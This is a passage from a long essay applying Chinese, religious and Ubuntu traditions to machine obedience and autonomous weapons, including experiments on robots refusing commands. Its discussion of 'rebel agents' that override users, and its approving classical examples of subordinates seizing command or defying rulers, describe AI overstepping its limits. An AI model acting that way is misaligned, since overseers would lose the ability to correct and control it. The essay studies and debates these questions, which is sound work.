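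These schools are a poor guide to China's army today, because the Communist Party shaped its command structure. But philosophers and robot designers have begun applying the schools' ideas to machines, mostly robots in homes, classrooms and offices.

### Confucian roles and the duty to object

Confucius (551–479 BCE) thought order begins when people live up to their roles. In the *Analects*, the collection of his sayings, a duke asks about government, and Confucius answers that the ruler should be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. He also thought punishments only teach people to avoid getting caught, while good example and ritual teach them to feel shame.

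This hierarchy demands loyal objection, usually called remonstrance in English, as well as obedience. Confucius told a disciple who asked how to serve a ruler not to deceive the ruler, but to oppose him to his face. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a short text of uncertain date, another disciple asks whether a son is filial if he simply obeys his father, and Confucius sharply rejects the idea. He says that an emperor with seven ministers willing to argue with him would keep his realm even if he governed badly, and that a father whose son was willing to argue with him would not fall into wrongdoing.

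Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, classified ministers by whether they follow an order and whether the ruler benefits:

| | The ruler benefits | The ruler does not benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Minister follows the order | compliance | flattery |
| Minister goes against the order | loyalty | usurpation |

Xunzi therefore reserved the word "loyalty" for a kind of disobedience, which he divided into several degrees. A minister can advise the ruler and leave office if the ruler won't listen, or keep insisting at the risk of his life. He can join other officials to force the ruler to give way. He can even resist the order and borrow the ruler's authority to save the state. As an example of this last degree, Xunzi approvingly cites the conduct of the Lord of Xinling, who in 257 BCE used a stolen tally, a token that authorised troop movements, to take over his king's army and rescue a neighbouring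 state. When the general in charge doubted the tally, one of the lord's men killed him.

Other Confucian texts are more cautious. According to the *Book of Rites*, a minister whose ruler has ignored three remonstrances should leave, while a son whose parents have ignored three should follow them, weeping.

### Han Fei's standards

Han Fei (died 233 BCE), who reportedly studied with Xunzi, thought this asked too much of people. He wrote that an arrow-maker who waited for naturally straight wood would never make an arrow. He is the best-known Legalist, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy* calls that label inaccurate and prefers "the *fa* tradition", from a word for standards and laws. Its thinkers believed that people of every rank would always want wealth and fame, so a state should let them pursue these only in ways that benefit it. Han Fei added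 that sages and tyrants are both rare, so a state needs arrangements that work under a mediocre ruler.

Han Fei combined three ideas, position, law and technique, which the encyclopedia article *Han Fei* traces to three predecessors. Position means that people obey whoever holds the throne. Law means public rules. Technique is the ruler's own method of managing officials, which explains why Han Fei addressed most of his chapters to kings, as Goldin observes in *Introduction*.

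The ruler governs with "two handles", reward and punishment, and must keep hold of both. A minister who can hand out rewards will soon have followers of his own. To decide who deserves what, the ruler proceeds in steps:

1. A minister proposes a task and says what it will achieve.
2. The ruler assigns the task on the strength of those words.
3. The ruler compares the result with the task and the words, rewards a match and punishes a mismatch.

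The ruler also punishes ministers who achieve more than they promised, because if he accepts unexpected successes, he no longer knows what his officials are doing. *The Two Handles*, the chapter on this method, illustrates this with the story of a marquis who fell asleep drunk. The keeper of the royal hat saw he was cold and covered him with a robe. When the marquis woke, he punished the keeper of the robe for neglecting his duty and the keeper of the hat for overstepping his. He disliked the cold, but thought officials doing one another's jobs were more dangerous.

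Han Fei's standard resembles the engineering practice of checking a machine's output against its specification, though this comparison is an inference. It is stricter than the standard in Hepworth and colleagues' story of the evacuation vehicle, in which the commander approved a detour after the vehicle had taken it without permission. Han Fei would have treated the detour as an offence.

Han Fei knew that officials would try to game the system. He wrote that when a king of Chu liked slim waists, people in the capital starved themselves. He therefore advised rulers to hide their preferences. This makes flattery harder, but it also leaves honest officials guessing what the ruler wants, whereas mission command depends on a commander who explains the purpose. Punishing ministers whose results fall short of or exceed their proposals also encourages timidity, since they will promise only what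 they are sure to deliver.

### Wu wei and the general in the field

*Wu wei* literally means "non-action". The *Laozi*, the main early Daoist text, says that the Way never acts, yet leaves nothing undone. *Toward Pluralizing Reflection in HCI through Daoism* (2026) collects several modern readings, including the translation "effortless action" and three rules: leave alone what is going well, act without selfish desire when action is necessary, and don't impose artificial control. The *Laozi* compares governing a large state to cooking a small fish, presumably because the fish falls apart if the cook keeps turning it.

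In Han Fei's Legalist version of *wu wei* (non-action), the ideal ruler also does very little, but he does so to hide his wishes, and he keeps punishments ready. A Daoist ruler steps back so that people can follow their own nature. Even Confucius praised a legendary king who governed by doing nothing except sitting in his proper place. A designer who cites *wu wei* as a reason for less human supervision therefore still has to explain what keeps the system in order.

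Few of the modern applications do so. *Alternative AI Philosophy* (2026) contrasts *wu wei* with *youwei*, or forced action, to criticise current uses of AI in education. The rule about leaving alone what is going well resembles the role of a person on the loop, but it helps only someone who can tell when things have stopped going well.

*The Art of War*, traditionally attributed to Sunzi, says that a general need not accept every order from the ruler. A ruler hobbles his army if he orders it to advance without knowing that it cannot. If victory is certain, the general may fight even if the ruler forbids it, and if defeat is certain, he may refuse an order to fight. He must act only to protect the people and serve the ruler's interest, without seeking fame or avoiding blame. Mission command usually lets subordinates change how they carry out an order, but Sunzi's general can overrule the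 ruler on whether to fight.

The historian Sima Qian tells a story, perhaps a legend, that shows the danger. The king of Wu asked Sunzi to drill the palace women, who laughed at his commands. Sunzi ordered the execution of the two leaders, who were the king's favourites. The king sent word to spare them, but Sunzi replied that a general in the field need not accept every order from his king, and had them beheaded.

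### Confucian robots

Most of the research on Confucian robots comes from a group around Qin Zhu and Tom Williams, who began it at the Colorado School of Mines. *Confucian Robot Ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen 2019) starts from role ethics, a modern reading of Confucius in which people's duties come from their relationships. Designers of moral machines usually give them general rules or have them compare consequences. A role ethicist would first ask what role the robot has in relation to the people around it. For example, a nursing robot can appropriately ask about someone's medication, but the same question would be intrusive from a robot in a shop.

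Confucian classics name five basic relationships: ruler and minister, father and son, husband and wife, older and younger, and friend and friend. In *The Confucian Matador*, Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020) thought that only friendship clearly suits robots. They proposed a new set in which a robot can be someone's property, subordinate, teammate or friend, or can be paired with a person as expert and novice.

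Wen, Han and Williams, in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, turned the idea into software. Each of their norms has this form:

C ∧ Rel(a, b, role of a, role of b) ⇒ D Act

C stands for the circumstances, Rel for the relationship between a and b, and D for whether the action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For example, if b is taking an exam and a is b's teacher, then a must not give b the answers. When someone gives the robot a command, the program searches for norms that forbid the action and whose circumstances and relationship match its stored facts. If it finds one, the robot refuses and can explain why. If it finds none, which can happen because a relevant fact is missing, this check raises no objection.

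*Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* (Zhu, Williams and colleagues, 2020) argues that robots should object to improper requests, even if that means being less polite. The argument rests partly on the group's earlier experiments. In one scenario, a person tells a robot to destroy "the computer" in a room that contains two, and the robot asks which one. After reading or watching this exchange, people found destroying a computer more acceptable than before. By asking only a practical question, the robot seemed to treat the request as normal.

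The rest of the case comes from Confucian ideas about friendship. Good friends criticise each other to help both become better people, and they speak up early, because blame achieves less once the deed is done. This model suits a companion robot better than a weapon or an office assistant, which is closer to a subordinate. Two reviewers of the paper doubted that Confucians would encourage a son to rebuke his father. The *Classic of Filial Piety* does require the son to object, but the *Analects* says he should do so gently, so rank seems to affect the tone of an objection more than the duty to make it.

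The philosopher JeeLoo Liu, in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, instead wants designers to build Confucian virtues into robots. Under Liu's principles, a robot must above all fulfil its assigned role. It must also avoid doing to people what they would most dislike, if it has other options, and help them to improve morally when this doesn't conflict with the first two principles. Finally, it must refuse to help with immoral projects. It is unclear whether this duty to refuse outranks the assigned role, which one would need to know about an armed robot. Williams and colleagues think that such principles work better as questions for designers than as code.

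Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist, uses Confucianism to argue against robot rights. In *Confucian Proposal of Robots as Rites-Bearers Not Rights-Bearers*, Kim and Strudler point out that rights often set their holders against one another, which is a worry if people and robots come into conflict. They would give robots only role obligations, which people learn and perform through rites, a community's shared practices. Neuroscience News' *Rights or Rites?* presents this as another way to recognise a robot's moral status. On this view a robot could have a duty to object to an order but no right to resist being switched off, though this is an inference from the proposal. The proposal is more one-sided than classical Confucianism, in which a ruler owes his ministers proper treatment in return for their loyalty.

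### What the experiments found

Wen, Han and Williams showed 120 people videos of a robot refusing improper commands. Each participant saw the robot in four roles. It either refused without a reason or cited the circumstances, its role, or both. Giving a reason generally worked better than a bare refusal. When the robot was a subordinate, people rated it as more reliable and capable if it cited its role, but when it was a teacher, citing the circumstances worked better. The wording may explain much of this, since people may have preferred whichever answer was more informative. In the subordinate video, someone asks the robot to tell Riley to take out the trash, and "Riley is my supervisor" explains a refusal much better than "I'm in the workplace."

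Wen, Kim and colleagues, in *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, tested whether a robot's moral language changes behaviour. In four online experiments, 316 American crowdworkers counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in two old texts. Between the texts, a robot on video gave some of them a norm-based message, that accepting payment obliged them to provide good data. It gave others a role-based message, that a good paid participant helps researchers, and only thanked the rest. The messages had an effect in two of 16 tests. The role-based message improved accuracy in one experiment and attitudes in another. Wen, Kim and colleagues suggest that the role-based message works when people have a chance to reflect or practise, but they acknowledge that some findings could be false positives.

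In a laboratory experiment reported in *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot’s advice* (Kim, Wen and colleagues, 2023), a robot encouraged 61 students, each given nine lottery tickets, to donate some to fellow students in need. The median donation was seven tickets after advice about their role as students and friends, and four after advice about universal moral rules. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), even on a test that assumed the effect could go in only one direction. Every student received advice, so the experiment can't show whether either version raised donations.

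In the largest body of evidence, three studies with 1,693 participants, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) found that a robot's moral advice did not deter cheating, whether it appealed to rules, character or Confucian roles. People who saw the robot as more morally capable were more likely to cheat, perhaps because they resented the pressure. In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, Elder (2023) weighs the proposal that robots should rebuke people against experimental results, and notes that English-speaking philosophers mostly regard shame as destructive, while Confucians associate it with moral growth. The participants in these experiments were crowdworkers and students in the United States, so the results can't show how people raised with Confucian ideas would respond.

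An objection can be useful without improving anyone's character, because the person in charge learns from it what is wrong with an order. For that, the objector has to give the real reason. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, asked people how a robot should refuse a command that is both wrong and beyond its abilities, such as throwing hot coffee at someone. They concluded that the robot should consistently give the moral reason. If it says only that its arms are too weak, people may assume that a stronger robot would obey.

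### Should a machine object and then defer?

Together, the old texts and this research suggest an argument about how a good artificial subordinate should behave. The version below is a reconstruction.

1. A subordinate's role is to serve the superior's real purposes as well as the wording of the order.
2. Subordinates sometimes notice a mistake that the superior has missed.
3. They should therefore object before acting, and say why.
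4. The superior has the recognised authority and answers for the result, and the subordinate may be the one who is mistaken.
5. A subordinate who overrode every order it disagreed with would in effect take over command.
6. Having objected, the subordinate should therefore defer.

Steps 1 to 3 are persuasive, but they assume that the subordinate's objections are worth hearing. A Confucian minister earned the right to be heard through years of study and self-discipline, and he showed he was serious by risking his life. A machine can object a thousand times a day without risking anything, and a busy supervisor will soon stop reading. A machine, like a smoke alarm, can be useful without being virtuous, but testers would need to measure how often its objections are correct and how often it fails to object when it should.

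Step 4 gives the superior the final decision, so it helps little when the superior is at fault. According to tradition, the last Shang king had his uncle Bigan's heart cut out for remonstrating. Han Fei compared a ruler to a dragon that people can tame and ride but that kills anyone who brushes against the scales under its throat. In 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote Mao Zedong a private letter criticising the Great Leap Forward, and Mao dismissed him. An objection may change nothing if its only recipient can ignore it, so designers also have to decide who else should see it.

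Step 6 has the weakest support in the texts. In the *Book of Rites*, only the son follows his parents after they have ignored his objections three times, while a minister in the same position leaves. In the *Analects*, Confucius calls two of his disciples merely adequate ministers, and adds that even they would not follow their lord in killing a father or a ruler. "Defer" therefore can't mean "carry out any order after objecting to it".

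At the other extreme, *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes *rebel agents*, AI systems that may reinterpret, change or override a user's commands under certain conditions. The Lord of Xinling would be their ancient model. The minister who leaves office is an intermediate case, because he withdraws his help without seizing the army. A machine could likewise decline a seriously wrong order while leaving people free to correct the machine, switch it off or do the job themselves. This is a better conclusion than step 6, although refusing can also do harm, as when an air defence system declines to intercept a missile.

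Han Fei would object that a minister who decides which orders are bad has taken over part of the ruler's position. Designers could answer him by limiting refusals to a short list that the superior knows in advance. But that list is a standard, and people can game it. A user could split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps or describe a school as a barracks. To detect this, the machine would need the judgment that the list was meant to replace.

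### The drone without a superior to hear it

In the test case, a drone loses its radio link and finds bystanders beside its target. A Confucian would say the time to object was before launch, when planning software could have flagged that the order did not mention people. Once the link is lost, nobody can hear a remonstrance. Xunzi's loyal minister disobeys an order when that serves the ruler, and holding fire probably serves a commander who would have to answer for dead civilians. But role ethics gives strangers weaker protection. Zhu and colleagues accept that a robot would have less concern for strangers than for its human teammates, and these bystanders are strangers to everyone who sent the drone. The Confucian philosopher Mencius, however, thought anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, whoever the child's parents were. The law of war is clearer here than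 role ethics because it protects civilians regardless of their relationship to the attacker.

Han Fei would compare the result with the task. If the drone spares the vehicle, it fails to do its job and oversteps its office, like the keeper of the hat. If it attacks, it also kills people, which goes beyond what anyone proposed. He could find fault either way, and since punishing a drone achieves nothing, he would presumably punish whoever certified it. This would encourage designers to write the missing rule before the next flight, but it would be too late to protect the people beside the vehicle.

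The *Laozi* calls weapons ill-omened tools, for use only when there is no alternative, so a Daoist might never have sent the drone and would probably want it to hold its fire. Sunzi would let a general in the field depart from orders because the general knows more than the ruler. The drone is also in the field, but it may not recognise the people there. Sunzi's permission would let the drone refuse to fire, but it would also let it go on attacking after the commander had restored the link and told it to stop.

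## Trust, duty and intention in religious traditions

Sunzi let a general overrule his king because the general could see the battlefield. In many religious traditions, seeing the battlefield is not enough. People may use force only on behalf of something higher, to which they must answer, or only in the right state of mind. On either view, someone with authority over life and death cannot simply pass it to whatever would use it most efficiently. Religious opponents of autonomous weapons tend to argue roughly as follows:

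1. Only someone who can answer for a killing may decide on it.
2. A machine cannot answer for anything.
3. A weapon that selects and attacks people without further human intervention makes that decision itself.
4. Nobody may therefore hand the decision to such a weapon.

This wording is a reconstruction, but Catholic officials have publicly defended nearly every step of the argument. Muslim, Buddhist and Hindu authors have written much less about autonomous weapons, so applying their older concepts to machines is mostly inference.

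### Trust and accountability in Islam

In the Quran (33:72), God offers the *amana*, or trust, to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They refuse it out of fear, but the human being accepts it. Many commentators take the trust to be obedience to God's commands, with reward and punishment attached. In everyday use, an *amana* is something that a person keeps for someone else and must return intact, such as money that a traveller leaves with a neighbour.

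Public office can be an *amana* too. In a well-known hadith (a report of Muhammad's words or deeds), his companion Abu Dharr asks to be appointed to office. Muhammad refuses because Abu Dharr is weak, and warns that office is a trust that brings disgrace and regret on Judgment Day to those who fail in its duties. Abu Dharr had a reputation for honesty, so the objection concerned his ability to carry out those duties.

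*Khilafa*, which modern writers often translate as stewardship, comes from a Qur'anic verse (2:30) in which God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth. Many Muslims today read this as humanity looking after the world on God's behalf. Early commentators also proposed other readings, for example that humans succeeded earlier inhabitants of the earth. Abu Bakr, the first caliph, reportedly rejected the title "God's caliph" and called himself the successor of God's messenger. An argument about AI that starts from stewardship therefore depends on a reading that is popular now but was once one of several.

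*Taklif* means being subject to God's commands, and it requires reason. In *al-Mustasfa*, a work on legal theory that he finished in 1109, al-Ghazali wrote that people must be able to understand a command before it can bind them, and that it makes no sense to address commands to inanimate objects, animals or small children. Yet a child who destroys someone's property owes compensation, which looks like an obligation. Al-Ghazali answered that the damage creates the debt, but the command to pay it applies to the guardian, and to the child only after the child has grown up. Similarly, a machine's damage can create a debt that its owner must pay, but unlike a child, the machine will never grow up and take over the responsibility.

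Accountability also presupposes some kind of will. The Mu'tazili and Ash'ari schools of Islamic theology both held people answerable for their acts, but they disagreed about what kind of will people have. The Mu'tazilis held that people create their own acts, while the Ash'aris, including al-Ghazali, held that God creates the act and the person "acquires" it.

Muslim jurists allowed rulers to delegate. Al-Mawardi, who worked in Baghdad in the eleventh century, distinguished a vizier of delegation from a vizier of execution. A vizier of delegation governs by his own judgment, so he must meet nearly all the conditions for being caliph, including justice and legal learning. A vizier of execution only carries out decisions and conveys messages, so the conditions are less strict. Al-Mawardi told the caliph to review what a delegated vizier had done and to look into affairs personally, because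 even trustworthy people may betray and sincere advisers may deceive.

Al-Mawardi's distinction between ministers who carry out decisions and ministers who make them also fits machines well. A missile that flies to coordinates chosen by an officer carries out a decision, while a weapon that chooses which of several people to attack makes the kind of decision al-Mawardi reserved for a qualified person.

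There is still little Muslim scholarship specifically on autonomous weapons. In *Islamic virtue-based ethics for artificial intelligence* (2022), Amana Raquib and colleagues base AI ethics on the objectives of Islamic law, which traditionally include protecting life. That objective could count against a weapon that nobody supervises, or in favour of one that kills fewer bystanders. In January 2023 a representative of the Mauritanian scholar Abdallah bin Bayyah signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Vatican's Academy for Life had launched three years earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence, Armed Conflict, Catholic Theological Ethics* (2020), the Catholic priest O'Brien observed that the Call does not alert people to the particular problems of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) mentions a 2023 interfaith statement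 that opposes killer robots, though its signatories may not have based their opposition on *amana* or *taklif*.

### Dignity and prudence in Catholic teaching

Catholics believe that people have dignity because God created them in his image, so it does not depend on what they can do. Writers on Ubuntu usually connect dignity with community. In *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence, the Vatican (2025) concludes that only a human being is a moral agent, someone who decides freely, accepts the consequences and can follow a conscience. Drawing on Pope Francis, it says that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference, whereas people can also decide "in their hearts".

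The note also mentions prudence, which Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) defined as right reason about things to be done. In this tradition, the word does not mean caution. Aquinas divided prudence into three acts: taking counsel, judging what one has learned, and commanding that something be done. He considered command the chief act and counted military prudence as a distinct form of the virtue. Software can help with counsel by comparing routes or estimating casualties, but a Catholic who follows Aquinas would leave the judging and commanding to a person.

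O'Brien quotes the Catholic Catechism, which leaves the decision on whether a country may defend itself by force to "the prudential judgment of those who have responsibility for the common good". The Holy See, the Church's governing body and a party to the CCW, extends this idea from going to war to each attack. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, its representative in Geneva, told the treaty's expert group in March 2024 that terms such as "unnecessary suffering" need interpretation, good faith and prudent judgment, according to RIIAL's *La Santa Sede ante la ONU*. He added that a machine is always an object and never the subject of an action.

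Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, has kept this position and given it more prominence. At the UN's Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, the Holy See called for a moratorium on AI weapons, as Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports. In May Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in which he wrote that nobody may delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". In October he criticised proposals to give AI systems legal personality. According to El Diario de Sonora's *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales* (2026), he feared that such proposals would hide human responsibility and leave injured people to deal with a faceless entity.

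The Holy See set out its case most fully in a paper of 19 November 2026 for the CCW's review conference. Avvenire's *A Ginevra un'Intesa di facciata sui killer robot* (2026) reports that the conference ended with only an agreement to keep working on rules. Payne, in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, quotes the paper's central claim, that machines "can make only calculations" while moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising others as people. RIIAL's *Santa Sede* summarises the Holy See's further argument that obeying the law of war is necessary but does not settle whether anyone may delegate lethal force to a machine. For this the Holy See relies on the Martens Clause, a rule dating from 1899 under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people where no treaty does. Lawyers disagree about whether that clause alone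 can make a weapon unlawful.

In the paper, the Holy See also says that whoever authorises force must take account of the setting, the system's limits and the foreseeable consequences. Interfaces must give that person a real chance to question and refuse a recommendation. Where operations move too fast for this, the Holy See does not accept nominal supervision as control. It wants documented roles and system logs so that the people who design, train, authorise and use the weapon can all be held to account.

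Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* gives the wording of the proposed ban, which covers weapons aimed at people and any weapon likely to cause "accidental human casualties". The second category is very broad. An autonomous missile that hunts radar stations doesn't target people, but anyone using it over a city should expect it to kill someone by accident. A ship's defence against incoming missiles on the open sea might fall outside the ban.

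Catholics disagree about the wider ethics of war. Just war doctrine, which grew out of the work of Augustine and Aquinas, permits force under strict conditions, and O'Brien describes pacifism as a respected option for Catholics but not an obligation. Leo wrote in the encyclical that just war theory "is now outdated", according to USCCB's *Encyclical* (2026). Yet the November paper does not dispute the lawfulness of armed defence, according to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026). The Holy See still needs concepts such as proportionality to say what a human should judge, and Catholics learned much of that vocabulary from just war doctrine.

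Dignity may be a reason to object to much of modern warfare, with autonomous weapons as the extreme case. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a personal essay on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, objects that a machine can end thousands of lives without anyone realising the weight of the decision. But artillery crews have long killed people they never saw, and a soldier who kills in a rage hardly respects the victim's dignity. The Vatican partly accepts the comparison, since it criticises remotely controlled weapons for also weakening people's sense of the weight of killing.

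### Intention in Buddhism

In the *Anguttara Nikaya*, a collection of early discourses, the Buddha tells his monks, "It is intention [Pali: *cetana*] that I call karma." Karma here means action that shapes the future of the person who acts, and an act counts as that person's karma because of the intention behind it. Crushing an insect on purpose therefore affects a person's future differently from treading on one in the dark, even though the effect on the insect is the same. Later commentators listed five conditions for a full act of killing: a living being, awareness that it is alive, the thought of killing it, an effort to do so, and its death.

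A weapon without a mind has no *cetana* (intention), so the killing cannot be its act. But a person can kill intentionally through tools or other people. The Buddhist commentators' list of ways to kill includes giving an order, throwing a missile and setting a fixed device such as a trap. The weapon's lack of intention therefore gives less support to a ban than it first seems to.

The early monastic code covers cases that resemble the use of autonomous weapons. A monk who digs a pit, thinking that whoever falls in will die, commits one of the gravest offences if a human being falls in and dies. He need not be nearby or know who the victim will be. The code treats a human accomplice differently. If a monk orders another to kill a particular man and the accomplice kills someone else by mistake, only the accomplice is guilty of that death.

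An autonomous weapon has no mind, like the pit, but it can pick the wrong victim, like the accomplice. Buddhist jurists would have to decide which comparison to follow. If the weapon killed the wrong person, the rule for accomplices would excuse the commander, and the weapon itself couldn't be blamed, so the rule for pits seems the better guide. The principle of *cetana* (intention) mainly prevents people from shifting their guilt to machines. It doesn't show that a careful sender does something worse by using a machine than by using a spear.

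Buddhists have also disagreed about whether any intention can justify killing. In one early discourse, the Buddha tells a professional soldier that a warrior who dies in battle with his mind set on killing will be reborn in hell. In a later Mahayana scripture, a ship's captain kills a robber out of compassion, to save 500 passengers and spare the robber the karma of murdering them. D. T. Suzuki, the best-known interpreter of Zen to the West, went further and wrote of a swordsman that the sword, not the man, does the killing. Critics such as Brian Victoria, the author of *Zen at War* (1997), regard such language as a way for soldiers to avoid responsibility, and it would let someone who launches a drone do the same.

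### Duty in war and Kautilya's tests

In the *Bhagavad Gita*, part of the Sanskrit epic the *Mahabharata*, the warrior Arjuna sees relatives and teachers in the enemy army and puts down his bow. Krishna, his charioteer and a god, urges him to fight. Krishna bases much of his argument on *dharma*, which here means the duty that comes with a person's place in society. He says that a warrior's duty is to fight in a just battle, and that it is better to do one's own duty badly than someone else's well. He also tells Arjuna to act without craving the results.

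The ideal warrior of the Bhagavad Gita resembles a machine in having a function and no anger or craving, but an autonomous weapon cannot refuse its function as Arjuna could. Krishna tells Arjuna that the enemy warriors are already doomed and that he need only be the instrument. Near the end, though, Krishna tells him to reflect on everything he has heard and then do as he wishes. Arjuna has refused, argued and asked questions for most of the poem, and he fights because he has come to agree.

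Modern Hindus have read the *Gita* in different ways. Bal Gangadhar Tilak, an Indian nationalist, read it as a call to act in the world, while Gandhi read the battle as a struggle inside each person. B. R. Ambedkar, who campaigned against caste and later became a Buddhist, criticised it for defending caste duties. His criticism matters for any use of *dharma* in AI ethics, because doing the duties of one's station can be wrong if the system that assigns stations is unjust.

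The *Arthashastra*, a manual of statecraft that tradition attributes to Kautilya, probably dates from around the first centuries CE. Kautilya treated delegation as a practical problem. He reasoned that a king cannot govern alone and must therefore find out what his agents are like. He recommended secretly testing ministers with piety, money, lust and fear. In the money test, the king dismisses a general, who then sends agents to offer each minister a bribe to join a plot against the throne. A minister who refuses may manage revenue or the treasury. Only those who pass all four tests become close advisers, and those who fail them all go to posts such as mines and forests.

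Passing one of Kautilya's tests qualifies a minister for a particular kind of work but does not prove that he is trustworthy in general. Kautilya also warned that a test can corrupt an honest man, as poison spoils clean water. He thought that men, like horses, change once they are put to work, so he wanted officials inspected daily. He told the king to believe a spy's report when three spies who did not know each other agreed.

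These rules also make sense for buying an autonomous weapon, although applying them to weapons is an inference. They would imply that passing trials at sea does not qualify a system for use in a town, that someone should keep checking the system after deployment, and that three sensors should not all depend on the same software. Kautilya offers no support for the view that only an accountable being may act for the king. But his tests work on ministers partly because ministers want money and fear death, and machines have no such motives.

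### Does the non-delegation argument hold?

Defenders of autonomous weapons often reject the claim that only an answerable person may decide to kill. According to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), their main ethical argument is that a precise and reliable weapon might comply better with the law and kill fewer civilians. If so, insisting on a human decision would lead to more deaths, and the people killed would have dignity too.

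A religious reply is that good results do not make someone fit to judge. In another hadith, Muhammad says that a judge who rules in ignorance will go to hell, and the eighteenth-century Yemeni scholar al-San'ani took this to apply even when the ruling happens to be right. The comparison with autonomous weapons is imperfect, because a well-tested weapon does more than guess. Casualty figures cannot refute this view, because it is a moral commitment, but they can make it harder to defend. If machines came to spare many more civilians than soldiers do, believers would have to explain why their commitment justifies the additional civilian deaths.

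The claim that a machine cannot answer for a killing is much easier to defend for present machines than for future ones. Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, argues against autonomous weapons on the grounds that they lack a conscience and do not understand human dignity. Catholics regard this as a permanent difference between persons and artefacts. Other traditions leave more room for change. Al-Ghazali asked whether a being could understand a command, and AI systems already behave as though they understand many. The Dalai Lama, in conversations with scientists published in 1992, did not rule out that a computer might one day support consciousness. Even a conscious weapon would not be accountable in any useful sense unless the victims' families could make it explain its actions and put things right.

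The claim that the weapon makes the decision is the most doubtful of the three. Someone who sets a machine's task is already accountable for that act, like the monk who dug the pit. The Vatican itself writes that people who use AI to accomplish a task are "ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated". If that is true of weapons, the people who use them remain responsible, and the objection must rest on something other than a loss of responsibility.

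Intention probably depends on how much the person decided. An officer who orders a missile to sink a particular warship has decided on that attack, whatever the guidance software does on the way. But if the officer tells a swarm to kill fighting-age men in a district, the officer has chosen only a category, and the software determines who dies. The ICRC asks for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intention and the consequences of a specific attack. Because this connection is a matter of degree, the argument supports strict limits on targets, time and place better than it supports a ban on every weapon that selects its own target.

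Most traditions also accept that commanders give broad orders to people. But a soldier who receives such an order is another accountable person, who can see that a man is surrendering and refuse to shoot. Al-Mawardi's delegated vizier needed legal learning for a similar reason. Replacing the soldier with a machine removes a conscience between the order and the killing, even if a human sets the machine's task. This loss matters most when the targets are people.

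### The drone without a link

In the test case, a drone that has lost its radio link detects bystanders beside its target. In its November paper, the Holy See asks that controls keep working when communications deteriorate. Only a restriction set before launch could meet that demand here. The Holy See might also forbid the mission altogether, since anyone sending the drone over a populated area should expect accidental deaths, even though its target is a vehicle and not a person.

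Classical Muslim jurists debated a similar case, in which an enemy shelters behind women and children. Many allowed an attack if it was militarily necessary and the attackers aimed at the fighters. Malik and al-Awza'i, two eighth-century jurists, reportedly forbade it. Someone has to judge whether the attack is necessary under the first rule, or recognise the civilians under the second, and this drone may be unable to do either.

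If the drone attacks, the families will want to know who owes them compensation. The Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, which drew on Hanafi law, gives the example of one man who digs a well in the public road and another who throws someone's animal into it. The man who threw the animal pays, because a direct cause takes precedence over an indirect one. If a lawyer treated the drone as the direct cause, the commander would owe nothing and the families would be left with a claim against a machine. Under al-Ghazali's definition, the law cannot be addressed to the drone, so a judge should treat it as the commander's tool.

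After the great battle in the *Mahabharata*, Ashvatthaman launches a weapon that could destroy the world, and Arjuna launches another to stop it. Sages beg both men to withdraw their weapons. Arjuna succeeds because he has the self-discipline that recall requires. Ashvatthaman lacks it and cannot recall his weapon, so he turns it on the unborn children of his enemies, and Krishna condemns him to wander the earth alone for 3,000 years. A commander who took the story as a rule would not launch a drone that could keep attacking after its communications link failed.

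## Control by a community: Ubuntu and Indigenous accounts

Most traditions of command ask what the person who launches a weapon must know, intend or answer for. The people who live beneath the weapon appear mainly as possible victims. The British scholar John Williams (2021), in *Locating LAWS*, argues that the debate on meaningful human control leaves these people out because it assumes a particular kind of human being. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems, and this Williams is not the roboticist who works on Confucian robots.)

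### Which human?

Williams starts from the word "human" in "meaningful human control". Nobody can say what control is for, or how much is enough, without some idea of what a human being is. Choosing that idea therefore comes before deciding how much control is needed.

Williams then finds much the same person in three bodies of writing. Security scholars, drawing on the Cold War, imagine a calm strategist who weighs risks between great powers. Lawyers and ethicists imagine an individual who holds rights, follows rules and can stand trial. Engineers imagine a decision-maker so free of emotion that a machine might do the job better. Williams traces this figure to Western thought since the late eighteenth century, and notes that international law long used a "standard of civilisation" to decide which peoples deserved its protection. Yet participants in the debate treat this person as humanity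 in general and discount other forms of knowledge, so the people most likely to live under autonomous weapons have no say in what "meaningful" means. Many of them, in places such as Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen, already know what it is like to live under drones.

Williams distinguishes this argument from the charge that autonomous weapons, or the rules about them, are neo-colonial. That charge concerns results, such as rules that help former imperial powers dominate their former colonies, and Williams takes no position on it. The argument in *Locating LAWS* concerns whose knowledge counts, so it could apply even to a treaty that treats every state fairly, if that treaty rests on one idea of the human being.

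Williams proposes four lines of research:

- a more honest history of how Western states have used force, and of how academic disciplines grew up alongside it;
- fieldwork with the communities that autonomous weapons are most likely to affect, with those communities in the lead;
- the use of non-Western philosophy to question current ideas of agency and accountability;
- a challenge to myths of Western technological superiority.

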